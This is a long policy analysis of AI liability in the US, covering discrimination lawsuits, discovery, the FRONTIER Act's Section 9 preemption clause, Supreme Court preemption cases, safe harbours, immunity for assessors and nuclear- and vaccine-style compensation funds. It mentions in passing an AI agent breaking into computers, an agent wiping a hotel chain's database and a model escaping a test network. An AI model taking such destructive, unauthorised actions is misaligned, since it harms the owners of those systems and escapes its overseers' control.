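Federal law already lets people sue over discrimination in jobs, housing and credit, and some have sued the companies that supply software used in these decisions. Derek Mobley says that more than 100 employers using Workday's hiring software rejected him. In 2024 a federal judge in California let him sue Workday as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she let him seek out other applicants aged 40 or over to join an age discrimination claim. SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, agreed to pay about $2.3 million and change how it scored tenants with housing vouchers, after applicants alleged that its scores discriminated by race and income.

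A newer approach uses credit-reporting law. The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a class action listed by AI Law Wiki, argue that an AI company's assessments of job applicants are consumer reports. If the court agrees, applicants would have the right to see and correct those assessments.

Private suits matter more now because President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases about unintentional discrimination. Existing law has fairly strong prohibitions but does little to give applicants the information they need to prove a violation. Liability is also less clear for the developer of a general-purpose model that an employer uses to rank applicants than for Workday, which sold software specifically for hiring.

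### What came out in court

Lawsuits can reveal facts that no reporting law requires companies to disclose. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, the authors suing Anthropic learned that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. California's SB 53 does not require developers to disclose anything of the kind. In Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit mission, the judge ordered hundreds of exhibits unsealed, according to Particle.news' *Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit Set for April 27 Jury Trial in Oakland*. Testimony in that case also revealed that OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had written a 52-page memo accusing Sam Altman of a pattern of lying, which a regulator would want to know when judging whether to trust a company's safety promises.

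But discovery gives evidence to the parties, not to the public. Judges often let companies keep documents confidential, and a settlement can end a case before the evidence comes out at trial. Garcia (2025) told senators that Character Technologies would not let her see her son's last messages, which it called trade secrets. Her case then settled 15 months after she filed it. Discovery is also too slow to warn other companies about an AI agent that is breaking into computers this week. A 72-hour incident report is meant to provide that warning.

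### Mass casualties

If an AI-assisted attack killed thousands of people, the victims' families could bring the same negligence and product liability claims as the widow in Florida, and they would face the same defences. If a court accepts that OpenAI could not have foreseen one gunman's plans, a developer will argue the same about a terrorist group's. The families might have a better answer if the developer's own tests had shown that its model could help with biological weapons, because the danger would then have been foreseeable even if the particular attacker was not.

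The claim that existing law is enough is weakest here, because the families could win on every legal point and still not collect most of their damages if the developer couldn't pay.

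## What protection from state laws and lawsuits would developers get in return?

State tort claims help people harmed by AI only as long as Congress doesn't block or limit those claims. Most federal proposals would give developers some protection in exchange for new duties. That protection could be preemption, which overrides state rules, or a limit on liability, which restricts lawsuits by people the developers harm. A preemption clause can also block those lawsuits if courts read it to cover tort claims, and the wording of the FRONTIER Act leaves some room for that reading.

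### From a ten-year ban to three subjects

The first attempt at preemption would have given states almost nothing in return. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) warned that the bill threatened state laws in five areas, including children's online safety and governments' own use of AI. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove the ban from the bill, according to Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*.

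Congressional Republicans tried again that November through the annual defence bill (Bullock, 2025, Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)), with President Trump's support (Insurance Journal, 2025). But 36 attorneys general from both parties opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, and Congress dropped the proposal in December. Days later, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

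The task force soon had some success. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Colorado law on AI discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The state agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court blocked the law three days after that, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). Colorado has since replaced the law with a less demanding one. In Missouri, a bill on AI liability ran into trouble because it might have cost the state $900 million in federal broadband money, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*.

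The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the federal government can use lawsuits and threats to funding to pressure a state to give way. A developer that expects more of this pressure has less reason to accept federal duties in exchange for preemption. But the next president could end the pressure, while a preemption statute would last until Congress repealed it.

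The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 was the first serious exchange of federal duties for limits on state laws. Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 ban, accepted federal duties on frontier developers. Trahan, who had wanted more oversight, accepted a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

How much the freeze would have covered was disputed. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expected courts to look at a law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode California's ban on selling meat from pigs too weak to walk, because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. Bullock reasoned that courts could likewise strike down a state chatbot law if companies could obey it only by changing how they trained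 their models.

*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replied that Bullock had overlooked the word "model". Most state laws regulate finished products, and a company can usually comply by adding filters, age checks or crisis messages after training. That is a good answer for most chatbot laws, but some laws regulate training. According to the Washington Examiner, Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

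State lawmakers from both parties objected in a letter published by ARI (2026), partly because the freeze could block laws against training models on child abuse images. A coalition of advocacy groups told Congress that the ban was the main part of the proposal and "the rest is wrapping", according to Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026).

### What Section 9 would block

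The July bill dropped the freeze. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would instead bar states permanently from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subject areas:

- disclosure about catastrophic risk, including safety plans, test results and a model's relevant abilities;
- outside audits and assessments of how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including any approval a developer would need before release;
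- reports to the government about safety and security incidents.

The section says that states could still do four things:

- apply general laws that do not target AI developers;
- regulate how people and companies use or deploy AI, as long as this puts no substantive obligation on developers over training, evaluation or release;
- protect minors from harm caused by the use of AI systems;
- set rules for state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

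Representative Lori Trahan's summary of the bill lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as its targets. The word "new" in the bill leaves slight doubt, because California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new. But California would probably lose, because the section bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them. Naming the three laws in the bill would remove the doubt.

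The list of subjects covers disclosure, audits and incident reports but not safety standards, so a state could apparently still order developers to isolate their test networks. But it couldn't require them to hire an auditor to check the network or to report an escape from it. Its attorney general would have to rely on subpoenas, complaints and press reports, much as Bonta did after the Hugging Face attack.

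The part on incident reports also covers more than catastrophes. It applies to "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and the serious events it lists are only examples. If a state required companies that train diagnostic models to report every error that injured a patient, a developer could argue that this was a new reporting duty and that Congress had forbidden it. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* warns of similar problems for laws that protect patients and consumers. Limiting the clause to incidents that involve catastrophic risk would fix this.

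Section 9 also protects more companies than the rest of the bill regulates. It defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no minimum size. A small company making diagnostic software would not have to file federal incident reports, but it could use Section 9 to resist a state's demand for them. The gap is probably smaller for disclosure and audits, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models. But a frontier laboratory with little revenue would still have no federal duty to publish a safety framework, and no state could impose one.

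### Would injured people still be able to sue?

Section 9 does not mention tort claims, so courts would have to decide whether a duty that judges and juries enforce counts as a state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement". Four Supreme Court cases on older safety laws suggest how courts might approach the question.

| Case | What the victim alleged | What federal law said about state law | Could the claim proceed? |
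|---|---|---|---|
| *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) | Her car should have had a driver's airbag | Barred different state safety standards but preserved common-law liability | No |
| *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) | A boat motor that killed his wife should have had a propeller guard | Barred a different state "law or regulation" but preserved common-law liability | Yes |
| *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) | A heart catheter that burst was badly designed and labelled | Barred any different or additional state "requirement" | No |
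| *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) | A drug's label gave too weak a warning about injecting it into a vein | Had no clause barring state law on drug labels | Yes |

Developers' best argument comes from *Riegel*, where the Court held that when Congress refers to a state's "requirements", it normally includes duties under tort law. A jury that makes a medical company pay for an unsafe design is in effect requiring a different design. The FRONTIER Act also uses the word "requirements", so a developer could argue that a verdict for failing to warn about a model's dangers imposes a duty to disclose them.

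The victim can first answer that the exception for general laws covers negligence law, which is not new and applies to plumbers and airlines as well as AI developers. Riegel's side also pointed out that negligence law was general, but the medical device statute had no such exception. *Sprietsma* helps the victim less, because the FRONTIER Act's wording is broader. The Court in that case relied partly on the phrase "a law or regulation", which suggests a rule written by a legislature or agency, and the Act adds "or other requirement".

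A developer could reply that a court is no longer applying a general law when it creates a special duty for AI companies. For example, a state's highest court might hold for the first time that developers must warn the public when a model becomes able to help make a biological weapon. The claim would be called negligence, but the duty would apply only to AI developers. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, found no case law that clearly shows what "generally applicable" would mean for AI, and expected courts to disagree.

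The bill's treatment of IVOs gives victims a stronger argument. The bill expressly makes IVOs immune from claims "under Federal and State law" but gives developers no such immunity. If Congress had wanted to protect developers from lawsuits by injured people, it could have used the same words. The Supreme Court has also been reluctant to assume that Congress meant to leave victims without a remedy. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), it let a jury award punitive damages over plutonium contamination even though only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety.

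Adkins, Pepper and Sykes note in *Federal Preemption* that the Supreme Court has only "at times" presumed that Congress did not mean to displace state law. In 2016, the Court declined to apply that presumption to a statute with an express preemption clause.

Whether Section 9 blocks a lawsuit may depend on the claim. It should not affect a suit by the hotel chain whose database an AI agent wiped, because that claim would be about careless design, not disclosure, audits or incident reports. The claims most at risk are that a developer failed to warn people about a catastrophic danger or failed to get an outside assessment. Victims of a mass-casualty attack would be the most likely to need those claims.

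In *Geier*, the Court rejected a common-law claim by five votes to four because it conflicted with a federal regulation, even though the car safety law expressly preserved common-law claims. Regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices and introduce them gradually, and a verdict that every similar car needed an airbag would have defeated that plan. The exceptions in Section 9 are weaker than the clause in *Geier* because they limit only what "this section" does. A developer could still argue that a tort claim conflicts with another part of the Act.

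For example, a developer probably wouldn't be protected from a state lawsuit just because its IVO had judged its safeguards acceptable and the Commerce Secretary had chosen not to suspend the model. In *Wyeth*, federal approval of a drug's label did not protect the company, because the company could have strengthened the warning itself. In *Sprietsma*, the Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and decided not to require them, but the Court held that this did not bar the claim. But if Commerce ordered a developer to keep a dangerous ability secret for security reasons, the developer could hardly owe damages for failing to disclose it.

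Most tort claims would therefore probably survive the FRONTIER Act, though developers could contest the rest for years. Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act draft is clearer. Its savings clause protects any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", according to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, so judges would not have to guess whether negligence is covered. The draft would not end every dispute, because some of its provisions override conflicting state law. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors could do better by adding one sentence saying that nothing in the Act, or in any decision under it, bars a claim for damages under state law.

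### Is the exchange a fair one?

Bullock thought the June draft would do more harm than good because of its broad preemption, but he called "one-to-one" preemption a very reasonable compromise. Under that approach, state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports would give way to strong federal rules on the same subjects. Section 9 comes close to that. Its narrower clause also won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft because it considered the preemption clause too broad. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from Lori Trahan's office, attributes the group's new position to the narrower clause. The office has an obvious interest in that explanation, but the text did change in the direction the group had asked for.

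ARI still objects to the timing, because preemption would take effect at once and the federal duties would start later. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California could no longer enforce its rules on safety frameworks from that day, but the federal framework duty would not begin until March 2028. If Commerce licensed the first suitable IVO that same month, the largest developers would not need one until March 2029. Illinois's audits, due to start in 2028, would never begin. Companies might keep publishing their frameworks in the meantime, but no law would require them to. Congress could avoid the gap by ending each state duty on the day its federal replacement starts.

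ARI also objects that the preemption has no end date. Bullock had a similar worry about the June draft, since state legislatures pass AI laws much more readily than Congress does. If the federal rules proved too weak, states could not strengthen them, and Congress might take years to act. But a fixed end date could leave companies unsure which rules would apply to a model they were about to spend years developing. A compromise would let the preemption lapse if Commerce missed its deadlines or no suitable IVO came forward.

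Industry wants a single set of rules. Jay Obernolte's office presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. TechNet, which represents technology executives, also called for a federal framework and described the broader June proposal as a constructive starting point. The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier safety than for most subjects because the three state laws are so similar. Their differences in deadlines and audits are a minor burden for a company with billions in revenue.

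Some state officials are open to preemption. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, wrote in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE* that the best system would preempt state authority in most areas and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this by letting attorneys general who opt in sue over most violations. Some Republicans oppose preemption. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner.

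### Protection for passing an assessment

Other proposals would protect a developer from lawsuits if it met agreed standards. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House on AI, set out the best-known version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers that followed them. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. If a private body became lax, the government could revoke its licence, and the developers it had certified would lose their protection.

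Ball worries that making safety policy through tort law is slow and unpredictable. A jury decides years after the event what a developer should have done, and another jury may decide differently. Specialists could set a standard in advance and update it as models change. Developers would then know what they had to do, and in return for protection they might accept more scrutiny than Congress could agree to impose.

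Victims of misuse would bear the losses. If a criminal used a certified model to shut down a hospital, the hospital could sue only the criminal, who would probably be hard to find and unable to pay. A certified developer would also have less reason to fix dangers that the standard did not cover. Because developers would choose which body certified them, the bodies might compete by being easy to satisfy. The threat of losing a licence would help only if officials noticed the problem before a disaster.

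Several bills offer protection on different terms. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products for clients, if the developer publishes specified information about the model and has not been reckless. Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported in 2026, went furthest: it would have protected a frontier developer from liability even for mass deaths caused by its carelessness, if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

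Texas's 2025 AI law contains a milder safe harbour, which gives a company that follows a recognised risk framework a defence when the attorney general seeks penalties. That seems reasonable, because fines are meant to punish and a company that followed good practice may not deserve punishment. But compensation is meant to cover a victim's losses, which are the same whether or not the company followed a framework. Legislators who want to reward good conduct could also limit punitive damages, or let a court presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

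Some developers might offer to carry insurance instead of facing liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, rejected that exchange, arguing that insurance complements clear tort liability and does not replace it. Liability insurance covers only what the developer legally owes, so victims would receive nothing from the policy if the developer were not liable.

### Immunity for the assessors

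The FRONTIER Act would give its strongest protection to IVOs rather than developers. IVOs would be immune from lawsuits except for willful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone. A hospital that lost only equipment therefore could not sue an IVO, even if the IVO had deliberately approved a dangerous developer.

The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of willful misconduct from the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, an emergency health law that also set up a fund for people seriously injured by the products it protects. The fund received more than 13,000 claims over COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, and had paid only a few dozen by 2025. The bill adopts the law's immunity but doesn't create a fund.

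The practical case for the immunity is that few organisations would take the work without some limit on liability, and insurers might refuse to cover those that did. An IVO might earn $20 million a year from assessing a developer whose model could do $50 billion of damage. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for relying on such bodies instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, but that approach fails if nobody applies for a licence.

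But the bill goes further than this problem requires. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that carelessly missed an obvious danger could lose its licence but would owe the victims nothing. Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability at, say, ten times its yearly fee and require it to carry insurance for that amount. An IVO earning $20 million would then risk $200 million, which is enough to make it careful but small compared with the possible damage.

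The immunity could also reduce what victims collect from the developer. In some states, a jury may assign part of the blame to a body that nobody can sue, and each defendant pays only its own share. If the jury blamed the developer for 60% of a $100 million loss and the IVO for 40%, the victims would collect $60 million.

### Two schemes that limit lawsuits but pay victims

Congress has limited dangerous industries' liability before, sometimes requiring them to fund compensation for victims in return. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the nuclear industry owes for an accident. Each large plant must carry $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. In a serious accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims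 don't have to prove carelessness. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, insurers began paying evacuated families' living costs within days.

Victims bear any losses above the cap unless Congress decides to help, and the Act only commits Congress to consider it. But the shared fund gives each operator a reason to care about its competitors' safety. Five frontier developers could build a $16 billion fund by committing about $3.2 billion each, and might then object if one of them ran a reckless test.

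Congress took a different approach with vaccines in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. It set up a fund to compensate people injured by routine vaccines. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. Claimants go first to a special federal court and don't have to show that anyone was at fault. If an injury appears on an official list and began within the stated time, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. The fund covers medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and has paid out more than $5 billion. Claimants can refuse an award and sue the manufacturer, but in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) the Supreme Court held that they can't argue that the vaccine's design was defective.

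A similar fund for AI could compensate people whose injuries are too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit. Charging 50 cents a year for each of 100 million American users would raise $50 million a year, enough for 200 payments of $250,000. Deciding which injuries to cover would be hard. Doctors know which reactions tend to follow a vaccine and how soon, but nobody has comparable evidence on which suicides or delusions a chatbot caused. A fund would work much better for a database that an agent's logs show it wiped than for a death with many possible causes.

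### Who pays when an approved model causes harm?

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets passes its assessment, and a customer then uses its model in an attack that causes $30 billion in harm. The attacker has no money. The table shows who would bear the loss under each arrangement, ignoring the victims' own insurance.

| Arrangement | Who would pay | What victims would bear |
|---|---|---|
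| FRONTIER Act as written | The developer, up to $20 billion, if tort claims survive and victims win | At least $10 billion |
| Ball's certification scheme | Nobody, because the harm came from a customer's misuse | All $30 billion |
| Presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care | The developer, up to $20 billion, if victims prove it was careless | At least $10 billion |
| Shared fund on the nuclear model | All the developers together, up to $16 billion | At least $14 billion, unless Congress helps |
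| Fund on the vaccine model | Users, through a charge on the product | Property damage, and injuries beyond what the fund could afford |

Under the FRONTIER Act, victims could collect $20 billion only if they won. If they had a 30% chance of winning, they could expect $6 billion on average, and they might wait years for it. Under the nuclear model, a shared fund would pay them up to $16 billion without a dispute over fault, and it would still have money if the developer went bankrupt.

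Congress could combine the two by having the shared fund pay first and leaving the developer liable for the rest if victims proved it was careless. Developers would gain much less from that exchange, so they might ask for broader preemption of state rules.
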